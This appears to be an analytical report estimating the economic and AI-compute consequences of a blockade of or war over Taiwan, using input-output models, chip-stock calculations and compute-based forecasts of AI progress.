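Economists usually trace these losses with an input-output table, which lists how much each industry buys from every other industry. In a simple example, a country's carmakers sell $100 billion of cars a year and spend $2 billion on imported chips and $28 billion on steel from local mills. The other $70 billion is their value added, mainly wages and profits, which counts towards gross domestic product (GDP). Chip imports then fall by 30 per cent.

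If carmakers cannot finish a car without its chips and cannot substitute other chips, car production also falls by 30 per cent. Carmakers lose $21 billion of value added and buy $8.4 billion less steel. If the steel mills use only local labour and materials, GDP falls by $29.4 billion, 49 times the $0.6 billion value of the missing chips.

If carmakers could replace half of the missing chips, the loss would halve to $14.7 billion. If they could replace all of them at twice the price, they would pay only $0.6 billion more. All three cases use the same table, so the result depends mostly on what the economist assumes about substitutes.

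Models of real economies do the same for dozens of industries. Under the strictest assumption, each industry follows a fixed recipe:

output = the smallest of (available amount of each input ÷ amount needed per unit of output)

One scarce input then limits production, however plentiful the others are. To work out the effect on suppliers, economists use an equation named after Wassily Leontief:

total output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand

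I is the identity matrix, and A holds the amount of each input needed per dollar of output, such as 0.28 for steel in cars. The inverse adds up the steel in the cars, the ore in the steel and so on up the chain.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) examines the short run, when firms cannot adjust. The length of that period varies greatly. Chipmakers found other sources of helium within months in 2026, but replacing TSMC's accelerator production would take years. The assumption that firms cannot adjust probably exaggerates the damage to many industries, but it describes AI chips quite well.

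### The $10 trillion estimate

*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, January 2024) estimated that a war would cost 10.2 per cent of world GDP. Bloomberg Economics (2026) updated the estimate in February to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade | Heightened tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
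| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |

A war would cost South Korea 23 per cent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 per cent. Bloomberg Economics assumes a 40 per cent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

The Bloomberg Economics model combines shocks to chip supply, trade and financial markets. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries cut output in line with their chip supply. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 per cent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. In a war, China also stops exporting chips and fighting disrupts shipping, so the cuts outside China reach 75 per cent for advanced electronics and 65 per cent for cars and home electronics.

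Bloomberg Economics assumes that the United States and China stop trading entirely in a war and that American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. If an industry loses both its chips and its export customers, the model counts only the larger loss, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, jumps by five standard deviations in a war and two in a blockade.

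Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 per cent of the world's value added. Cutting their output by 30 to 60 per cent would reduce world GDP by 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. The estimated loss from a blockade is 5.3 per cent of world GDP, so the remaining 2 to 4 percentage points must come from effects on suppliers, trade and financial markets.

The estimated cost of a war depends heavily on how far manufacturers can replace the missing chips. If all production that relies on chips stopped, the cost would rise from 9.6 per cent of world GDP to over 15 per cent. Bloomberg's industry analysts say smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 per cent, but sales of personal computers by only 30 to 40 per cent, because Intel supplies most of their processors. AI accelerators are more like smartphones, since TSMC makes nearly all of them.

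### Why estimates differ

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg's estimate of 5.3 per cent comes to about $5.9 trillion. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Rhodium left out international responses and second-order effects, and called its figure conservative and partial, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. Activity at risk also differs from lost GDP, because companies can make up some delayed sales later.

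Estimates also depend on the share of chips lost and the length of the crisis. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics assumed that a war would also severely reduce South Korean chip production, and it cut advanced electronics by 85 per cent instead of 75. Both of its studies assume that a war or blockade lasts a year, to keep the scenarios comparable, but its economists consider a few months plausible for a war and expect a blockade to end much sooner. A shorter crisis would cost less, but a three-month blockade could cost more than a quarter of the annual figure if idle fabs needed months to resume exports.

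A report by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimated that full G7 sanctions on China would cost $3 trillion, according to Mark Magnier of the South China Morning Post. Adding this to Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion estimate for a war would count some losses twice, because that estimate already includes a collapse in trade.

CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that financial markets would react first, and that their reaction would do far more damage than financial sanctions, at least in the near term. The real economy would feel the effects later, and the damage there would probably become as large only if there were a blockade, combat or something similar. Share prices could therefore crash in a crisis that did not interrupt chip shipments.

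Estimates for the United States alone also vary. A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that American output would fall 11 per cent if Taiwan's chips were cut off, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Bloomberg's estimate for a full war is much lower, at 6.6 per cent. The association represents American chipmakers, who were seeking government subsidies at the time.

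A working paper from the US International Trade Commission estimates the effect on prices instead. It finds that a major disruption in Taiwan would make logic chips 59 per cent more expensive in the United States, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington. AI companies could easily afford that, because memory accounts for most of the cost of an accelerator's components. They would have a much bigger problem if there were no accelerators to buy, and an average price for all logic chips does not capture that risk.

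Better models would need better data. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* quotes Rhodium's researchers, who point out that crucial information about chip supply chains is not public and that ripple effects are very hard to estimate.

### Is China or the United States more exposed?

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to an October 2026 Epoch AI report by Daniel Carey. Carey traced chips through input-output tables to model the loss of Taiwan's supply and a decoupling in which the United States and China stop trading chips with each other.

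Input-output tables can capture dependence that ordinary trade statistics miss. For example, an American company that buys machinery from Mexico may depend on Chinese parts inside that machinery. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) found that counting such links shows the United States to be much more reliant on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, than trade data suggest.

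Carey's ratio compares how vulnerable the two economies are, but does not measure how much either would lose. It is close to the ratio in Bloomberg's blockade scenario, where China loses 2.8 times as large a share of its GDP as the United States (8.9 per cent against 3.2). The two studies use similar methods, so they do not independently confirm each other. In Bloomberg's war scenario the ratio is 1.7, partly because China keeps the older types of chips it makes and the rest of the world loses access to them.

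Countries rank differently under other definitions of exposure. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* ranks technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours highest, partly because much of the high-end design and manufacturing that uses chips takes place in the United States and Europe.

None of these rankings applies to AI compute. China is exposed largely because its factories put chips into many phones, cars and appliances. American companies buy most of the world's accelerators, so China could lose a larger share of its income in a Taiwan crisis even if the United States lost more new AI compute.

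Decoupling from China would affect chipmakers' revenue more than their capacity. ITIF estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break and would cut research and development by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent. AI chip factories are selling everything they can make, so customers elsewhere would probably buy most of the accelerators meant for China. The cut in research could make chips improve more slowly years later.

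ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) assumes that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule, so companies in South Korea, Europe and Taiwan could take over many of the sales American companies lost. BIS already applies that rule to advanced chips, so in a rupture China would find it harder to replace American AI chips than ITIF's model implies.

China could also do more damage than these estimates suggest. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* shows that a country has the most power over another when it can shut down a low-value industry at home and cause widespread losses abroad. Gallium and rare earth production fit that description well. Bloomberg's estimate of American losses leaves out critical minerals and magnets, so it may be too low.

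### Why GDP is a poor measure of lost compute

The data behind these models contain little information about AI accelerators. Bloomberg's input-output tables describe the economy of 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released, and its 2024 study used tables for 2018. Standard tables also put accelerators in the same industry as laptops and cameras. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer tables that separate semiconductors from other electronics, but they still group AI chips with other chips, such as those in washing machines.

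The averages probably understate the loss of AI chips. Bloomberg's 62 per cent is a share of capacity in a fairly broad class of advanced chips, whereas Taiwan makes nearly all AI accelerators. A blockade that cut smartphone production by 60 per cent could stop almost all deliveries of new accelerators.

GDP also measures what an economy produces in a year, while AI companies can keep using chips they bought earlier. The United States could therefore suffer a deep recession while all its data centres kept running. Its GDP could also keep growing after it lost most of its supply of new AI chips, if other industries kept their supplies.

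### How a crash could reduce AI compute

AI companies need money as well as working factories. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's main technology companies. These companies pay for data centres from profits, borrowing and share sales, and a recession or market crash would hurt all three.

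Share prices already depend heavily on chips. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that analysts expect chipmakers to provide more than half of the growth in S&P 500 companies' earnings in 2027. Goldman has warned that, even without a war, the index could fall by 19 per cent if earnings and valuations returned to their long-run averages. AI developers now also depend directly on the stock market. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion, according to Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*.

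Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash in AI shares and a slump in investment could make American losses larger than its model implies. None of the studies here, including Bloomberg's, estimates those extra losses or how many fewer AI chips companies would buy.

Whether a crash would reduce sales of new compute depends on whether factories or budgets limit purchases. Factories were the limit in May, according to CNAS (2026). Suppose AI companies want to buy 130 units of compute and factories can make only 100. If a crash cut budgets by 20 per cent, demand would fall to 104 and the factories would still sell everything they made. If American spending fell back to its 2025 level, a cut of about 43 per cent, demand would fall to 74 and sales would drop by about a quarter. Lower chip prices would make that drop smaller, since the same budget would buy more.

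In a war that stopped Taiwan's fabs, a financial crash would make little difference to AI compute at first, because there would be very few new chips to buy. Funding would matter more in a trade rupture or a long period of tension in which the fabs kept running but investors lost confidence. It would also matter during rebuilding. Replacing Taiwan's foundries would cost $350 billion, according to the 2021 estimate. That is less than half of what the American cloud companies are spending in 2026, but after a crash those companies might be unable or unwilling to pay it.

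Chinese AI companies would face the same problem with smaller budgets. Mint reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which follows Chinese technology shares listed in Hong Kong, fell by 13 per cent in two weeks after the remote-access rule. *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026) argues that a fall in global AI spending would do limited damage to China's GDP, because the country imports many of the components in its AI exports. Chinese technology companies could still find it much harder to raise money.

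Governments could make up for some of the lost investment. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill priority orders first, and Congress could lend or grant money for fabs and data centres. Beijing has more direct control over banks and could order them to keep lending to Huawei and CXMT. Both governments already treat AI as a matter of national security, so they would have a strong reason to protect investment in it. But they would also have to pay for weapons, energy and support for people who lost their jobs, and their armed forces would want some of the same chips.

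## How much compute would remain if Taiwan's output stopped

A financial crash would limit how many chips AI companies could afford, but if Taiwan stopped producing chips, there would be almost no new ones to buy. The remaining compute would depend mainly on how many chips were already installed and how fast the world had been adding more. The estimates in this section are original calculations, based mostly on Epoch AI's data, that readers can repeat with a calculator.

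### The basic calculation

The supply of new AI compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the total stock will grow equally fast if that rate holds. Supply grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

To find out what a halt would do, start with this formula:

next year's stock = today's stock + (surviving share × new supply) − chips that fail or are retired

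Suppose the world has 100 units of compute today. If the current trend continued, it would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. If all new supply stopped and no chips failed, it would still have 100 units, which is 40 per cent of what the trend would have given after one year and 16 per cent after two.

Some production outside Taiwan would probably survive. With the stock growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year, factories would be adding about 92 units a year when the halt began (100 times the natural logarithm of 2.5). If a tenth of that production survived and did not expand, it would add 9.2 units a year. The stock would reach 109 units after one year, or 44 per cent of the trend, and 118 units after two, or 19 per cent. Even if a quarter survived, the stock would be 49 per cent of the trend after one year and 23 per cent after two.

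Most of the loss comes from growth that never happens, so the assumed growth rate matters more than the surviving share.

| Growth of the stock without a halt | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 50% | 25% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% |

The highest rate is Epoch AI's older estimate of how fast total capacity had grown since 2022. The lowest may prove more realistic. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI also warns that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and might not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If growth was about to slow anyway, a halt would remove less compute relative to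 the trend.

### Using actual chip counts

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million during 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 33 million, the total stock would be about 53 million at the end of that year.

This projection is consistent with what is known about 2026. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make 23 million H100e, which leaves 10 million of the projected total for other companies. According to Epoch AI, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. This makes the number of chips uncertain but has little effect on the percentages if the errors are similar from year to year.

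Epoch AI does not publish a failure rate, so the calculation assumes that chips retire at an even pace between three and six years of age, the lifespan Epoch AI considers typical. Half have retired after four and a half years. Retirements have little effect at first because few chips are old enough. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 total only 1.6 million H100e, or 3 per cent of the projected stock.

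The table shows how much compute would remain if Taiwan's output stopped at the end of 2026. Percentages are shares of the trend, and the rows with retirements subtract the same retired chips from both the stock and the trend.

| Case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend without a halt | 137 million H100e | 345 million H100e |
| Full halt, no retirements | 53 million (39%) | 53 million (15%) |
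| Full halt, chips last three to six years | 52 million (38%) | 47 million (14%) |
| A tenth of supply survives, chips last three to six years | 57 million (42%) | 57 million (17%) |

The results are close to those of the simple version. If every chip failed after exactly three years, a full halt would leave 36 per cent of the trend after one year and 10 per cent after two. That assumption is very pessimistic, because owners would have good reason to keep old chips running in a shortage, but they would struggle to get spare parts for servers made in Taiwan.

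### Chips already in the pipeline

Computing power would keep rising for several months after production stopped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when suppliers deliver them, which may be before data centres install them. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, or only 12 million if it takes two quarters. In the same proportions, between 32 and 43 million of the projected 53 million would be running at the end of 2026. Data centres could still install the other 10 to 21 million after Taiwan stopped, so AI companies might not feel the full effect until the middle of 2027.

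If the fabs stopped but packaging and testing continued, unfinished chips could add to the remaining compute. Accelerators are sold about ten weeks after their chips leave the fab, so about 11 million more H100e would be in packaging and testing. Finishing them all would leave the world with 47 per cent of the trend after one year instead of 39 per cent, but few would reach customers in a war or a strict blockade.

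### A six-month blockade

The effect of a blockade would depend as much on the recovery as on the blockade itself. Suppose deliveries stopped for exactly six months, then resumed at their old level and grew at the old rate. The world's supply of compute would be six months behind schedule, at 63 per cent of the trend (1 ÷ √2.5), and would stay at that percentage until production caught up.

The world could have more compute than this if chipmakers kept adding machines and building fabs during the six-month blockade. If deliveries then returned immediately to the level they would have reached without the blockade, the world would lose only the chips it missed during those six months. It would have 77 per cent of the compute projected by the trend after one year and 91 per cent after two.

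A quick recovery is unlikely after a blockade severe enough to stop the fabs. Restarting them and turning new wafers into accelerators could take another six to ten months. A six-month blockade could therefore interrupt deliveries for 12 to 16 months, though partly finished wafers would shorten the gap. With no new chips for 16 months, the world would have 40 per cent of the compute it would have had on trend after one year, and 29 per cent after two.

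### Several years without Taiwan

If a war destroyed the fabs, it would soon be more useful to ask whether the stock of compute would grow or shrink than to compare it with the trend. At the trend's 2.5-fold growth, the world would have more than 2 billion H100e by the end of 2030, which would require a vast increase in spending and electricity.

Retirements matter much more over this longer period because the many chips sold in 2025 and 2026 would reach the end of their useful lives at about the same time. About a third of the projected stock would be gone by the end of 2029, and nearly two thirds by the end of 2030. If a tenth of pre-war supply survived, the total would stay near 57 million H100e until the end of 2028, then fall to about 39 million by the end of 2030. Restoring half of pre-war production in 2031 would raise the total to about 48 million, still less than the world had before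 the war.

Published guesses about how long recovery would take differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks too short because new fabs in Arizona have taken four to five years, but 15 years looks too long because several fabs are already under construction there.

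### The five scenarios compared

The next table applies the simple version of the calculation, which ignores retirements, to each scenario. The assumptions are illustrative, not forecasts, and the figures cover the whole world rather than either country.

| Scenario | Assumption | Share of trend after one year | Share of trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued truce | New supply stays on trend | 100% | 100% |
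| Technology and trade rupture | New supply is up to 20% below trend | 88–100% | 83–100% |
| Quarantine or blockade | Deliveries stop for 6 to 16 months | 40–77% | 29–91% |
| War over Taiwan | Up to a tenth of pre-war supply survives | 40–44% | 16–19% |
| Wider regional war | No new supply, and up to 10% of installed chips are lost | 36–40% | 14–16% |

A wider regional war looks only slightly worse than a war over Taiwan because losing Taiwan already stops nearly all supply. The difference would be greater later, when the world needed South Korean memory and Japanese materials to rebuild. Losses of installed chips would probably also be limited, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

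A mild quarantine could leave the world closer to the trend than the table suggests, because China might let most cargo through.

### Which country would lose more?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI would suffer far more than Chinese AI, and that China could even gain a decisive advantage. It points out that the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips, while China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in total under its CHIPS Act.

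*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is more doubtful. China also relies on foreign chips, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling to it and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. The essay adds that if both countries disabled each other's fabs, the larger American stock of chips might be an advantage, but it leaves open who would come out ahead.

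A rough calculation shows that the two arguments are partly about different things. It assumes that the United States keeps its 72 per cent share of the world's compute and gets no new chips after the halt. For China, it uses the Institute for Progress's 2027 figures, with and without remote access, and assumes that a war would end China's rental of about 1 million H100e abroad. Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in 2025, according to You and colleagues, and is expected to produce 880,000 in 2026. At the same growth rate, it would produce about 1.5 million in 2027.

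| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2026 | 38 million H100e | 4.6 million H100e |
| End of 2027 without a halt | 98 million | 6–8.8 million |
| End of 2027 after a full halt | 38 million | About 5 million |
| Compute lost | 60 million | 1–4 million |
| Share of trend left | 39% | 58–85% |

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the United States would lose far more compute than China, both in absolute terms and as a share of what it expected to have. But the United States would still have between seven and eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2027, only slightly less than its lead a year earlier. If Huawei kept growing at the same rate, the American lead would shrink to about five times by the end of 2028.

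After the shock, China's compute would still increase while America's stood still, so China would eventually catch up if nothing changed. With the same retirement assumptions as before, this would happen around the end of 2030. But it would require the United States to get no new chips for four years, which is unlikely with working fabs in Arizona. If the United States received a tenth of the world's pre-war supply each year, it would still have about twice as much compute as China at the end of 2030.

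Huawei might not be able to keep increasing its chip production during a war. Chinese companies still don't make enough memory for all of Huawei's chips, and SMIC's fabs need foreign parts. Chinese phone makers cut off from TSMC would compete with Huawei for SMIC's most advanced wafers. Beijing would also have many other industries to rescue, because China's economy as a whole is more exposed to chip shortages than America's, according to Epoch AI.

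The evidence therefore suggests that the American lead would shrink in the first two or three years, but that China would not overtake the United States. After that, who led would depend on whether the United States and its allies rebuilt faster than Huawei expanded, and could also depend on how the war ended. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if the fabs survived, China might use pressure on Taiwan to win access to their chips or looser export controls in a settlement. That would improve China's position more than anything Huawei could do in the same period.

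### How companies might divide the remaining chips

A frozen stock would not immediately freeze the compute available to the leading AI developers, because other companies use so much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
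| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 to 51 per cent of the chips that were running. Smaller developers, cloud customers and recommender systems used most of the rest. If the five had taken over all the remaining chips, they would have had two to two and a half times as much compute, an increase equal to about nine to twelve months of growth at the trend rate.

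In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic could get only part of this compute. Much of Meta's and Google's income depends on recommender systems, so neither company would give up many of the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry, so less was probably left for them to take by the end of 2026.

Unless governments stepped in, prices would largely determine who got the remaining compute. Without new chips, customers who earned the most from AI would outbid the others. The cost of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though supply was growing fast. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scarcity can also lead companies to rent chips from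 rivals. SpaceX's AI division has agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

Companies that own chips would be in a stronger position than those that rent them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. As customers' contracts expired, Google could keep more chips for its own models, while OpenAI would have to pay whatever its suppliers asked.

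Each developer would also have to choose between training and serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, counting research experiments as training. If it stopped serving users, it could roughly double its research and training compute, but it would lose most of its revenue. Cancelling experiments would be an easier way to enlarge its next training run, since experiments used more of its research compute in 2024 than final training runs did. Epoch AI calculates that 1 million H100e could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so the largest developers could keep training big models on the chips they already had.

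Armed forces would want some of the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect militaries to use AI to sort battlefield data and carry out cyber-attacks, and both uses would be most valuable during a war. The size of this demand is unknown because neither government publishes how much AI compute its military uses. If the Pentagon took 5 per cent of American compute, it would have about 1.9 million H100e, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The same amount would be about 40 per cent of the compute available to China in late 2026, so Beijing would face a much harder choice than Washington between military use and keeping its AI companies competitive.

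## How AI progress responds when compute grows more slowly

A two-year halt in chip supply would leave the world with about 16 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. How far AI models would fall behind also depends on how quickly developers find better algorithms, and researchers disagree about how much that progress depends on having more chips.

Compute drives progress in two main ways. Developers use it for larger training runs, which generally produce more capable models. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers also use compute for experiments, training many smaller models to find out which changes to the design, data or training method work. Researchers measure the resulting algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance.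 If a developer needs only a third as much after a year, algorithms have improved threefold. Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by this gain, so it grows 30-fold when developers use ten times as much compute and algorithms improve threefold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development (R&D) compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

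A halt would set AI progress back less relative to the trend if compute growth was about to slow anyway, and there are further reasons to expect such a slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that a single AI lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if current trends continued, but that longer lead times will probably delay this until about 2035. Training costs are also rising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that current frontier training runs cost about $500 million each and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

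### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate how much slower compute growth would slow AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed the measure for software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

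The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is experimental compute. F can be any smooth function. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Neither equation includes researchers, whether human or AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the main limit on finding better algorithms.

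The rest follows in a few steps. The time horizon depends on A × C, so its growth rate is the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by a sensitivity, s. This is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms settle into growing λ/β times as fast, because developers need ever more experiments to keep finding improvements at the same rate. Finally, if training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total:

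growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, s must have been constant too. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. If s is constant, the time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95 per cent once they corrected for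 how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon nearly three times as long.

This is reasonable support for a link between training compute and the time horizon, but the test covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test the more contestable half of the theory, that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small, but its size depends on an estimate of how much researchers contribute.

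The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. The time horizon at 50 per cent reliability then reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than if the old trend is simply extrapolated. This delay is longer because models reach a given task length later at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth. Both delays would be longer still if extra compute brought diminishing returns, for which the Llama and Qwen data give weak evidence.

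Time horizons have since grown much faster than this forecast's baseline. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and calculates that if that pace continued, AI models could complete tasks that take people several months by mid-2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon before the slowdown in OpenAI's spending had much effect, so the seven-year delay is out of date as a forecast.

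The faster growth is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Under the theory, doubling every three months instead of every seven should require compute to grow more than twice as fast. But the world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. Leading developers may have increased their own R&D compute faster than the world's total, though few have published figures since 2024. A simpler explanation is that algorithms have improved faster than the theory allows.

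### What a halt or a cut does in a more detailed model

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accounts for the work of AI and human researchers as well as compute. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

With one set of parameters, the model puts this milestone in 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027 and never recover, the milestone moves to 2039, 12 years after the halt instead of three. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the milestone slips by only about a year, to March 2031. A later halt causes a shorter delay partly because developers have already bought most of the compute they need to reach the milestone. A halt also barely affects algorithms at first, since researchers can run as many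 experiments as before. Algorithms fall behind gradually as researchers miss the additional experiments that new chips would have allowed.

In a modified version of the model, a developer loses 90 per cent of its R&D compute, rather than just having its compute stop growing. The developer cuts training, experiments and automated researchers in equal proportion. The modification is necessary because the original model treats all past training compute as if it had used today's algorithms. The modified version applies a better algorithm only to compute used after the algorithm is discovered.

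In this version, progress at first slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because the developer keeps finding better algorithms and gets more out of each remaining chip. In the median case, progress over the whole period is about six times slower than if the developer had kept all its chips but received no new ones. The 80 per cent range is wide, from 3.5 to 8 times, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms are improving now. The result also depends heavily on how much experimental compute contributes to progress, which the modellers estimated by asking AI researchers.

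The modellers think the real slowdown would probably be somewhat larger than they estimate, because their simplifications favour the developer with fewer chips. They treat AI progress as one continuous training run, but real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute.

A halt in Taiwan's production would not take working chips away from anyone, so the sixfold figure doesn't apply to the world as a whole. It is closer to what might happen to a developer that lost access to the rented data centres it relied on, or whose government took most of its chips.

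All these results depend on the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of them, which determines whether the time horizon grows at an increasing rate, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since revised the model, and its forecasts are now slightly earlier. The comparison between an early and a late halt is probably more reliable than any of the dates.

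### How fast algorithms improve

If algorithms could keep improving just as fast without new chips, a halt in chip supply would slow AI progress much less. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely because they measure different things.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means that algorithms became nearly three times as efficient each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They also found that additional compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

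| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.5-fold for small models, 2.5-fold at the frontier | Pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Compute needed for a given time horizon |
| Epoch AI, cited by Chan and colleagues | About 6-fold | Compute needed for a given score across many tests |
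| Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10-fold | All stages of training |
| Price data, cited by Chan and colleagues | 9-fold to 900-fold | Price of running a model of given ability |

The price figures are so high partly because hardware has also become cheaper. They matter if compute stops growing, because when models are cheaper to run, a company can serve more users, or run more AI researchers, on the same chips. But they do not measure how quickly developers could train better models.

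The training estimates may also overstate how much progress would continue during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs at different scales and finds that much of the gain appears only when developers also use more compute. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, greatly outperforms its predecessor in large training runs but has a much smaller advantage in small ones. If progress depends on ideas like this, researchers could keep finding them during a halt but lack the compute to benefit from them.

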